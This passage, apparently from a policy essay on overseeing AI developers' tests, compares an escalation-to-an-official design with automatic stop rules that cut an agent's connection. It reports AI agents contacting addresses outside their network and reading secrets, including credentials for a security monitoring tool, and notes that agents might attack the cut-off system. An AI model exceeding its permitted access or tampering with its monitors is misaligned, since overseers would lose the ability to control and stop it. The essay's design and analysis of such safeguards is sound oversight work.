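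This design suits the ambiguous training run, where a day's delay does little harm and a second opinion is valuable. It is a poor fit for the agent outside its network, because even a two-hour deadline would have left OpenAI only 40 minutes to act on July 19. An evaluator could also misuse the design by sending so many warnings that the official stops reading them carefully, and a company that wanted to influence the outcome would know which official to contact.

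Under automatic stop rules, the developer and its regulator agree in advance on conditions that stop the work without anyone having to decide, as in a reactor's automatic shutdown. For example, if an AI agent contacts an address outside its permitted list, software cuts its connection within seconds. OpenAI is building a version that would end a test if staff do not answer an alert soon enough.

The people who set the limits are accountable for them, so they should sign them. A developer could abuse the design by setting the limits too loosely, or by relaxing them after a few false alarms. A saboteur could trigger a stop on purpose. Agents might also attack the system. The secrets they read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the cut-off has to run somewhere the agents cannot reach.

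A private evaluator can test such a system without any power to give orders, so this design is the easiest to introduce under existing contracts. It would also stop the agent in the first invented case sooner than any inspector could. It would not protect against a danger that nobody had foreseen, and it would not help with the ambiguous training run, where there is no measurement on which to set a limit. Someone would also have to decide when the agent could go back online, and the events of July 5 to 7 are a good reason not to leave that decision to the developer alone.
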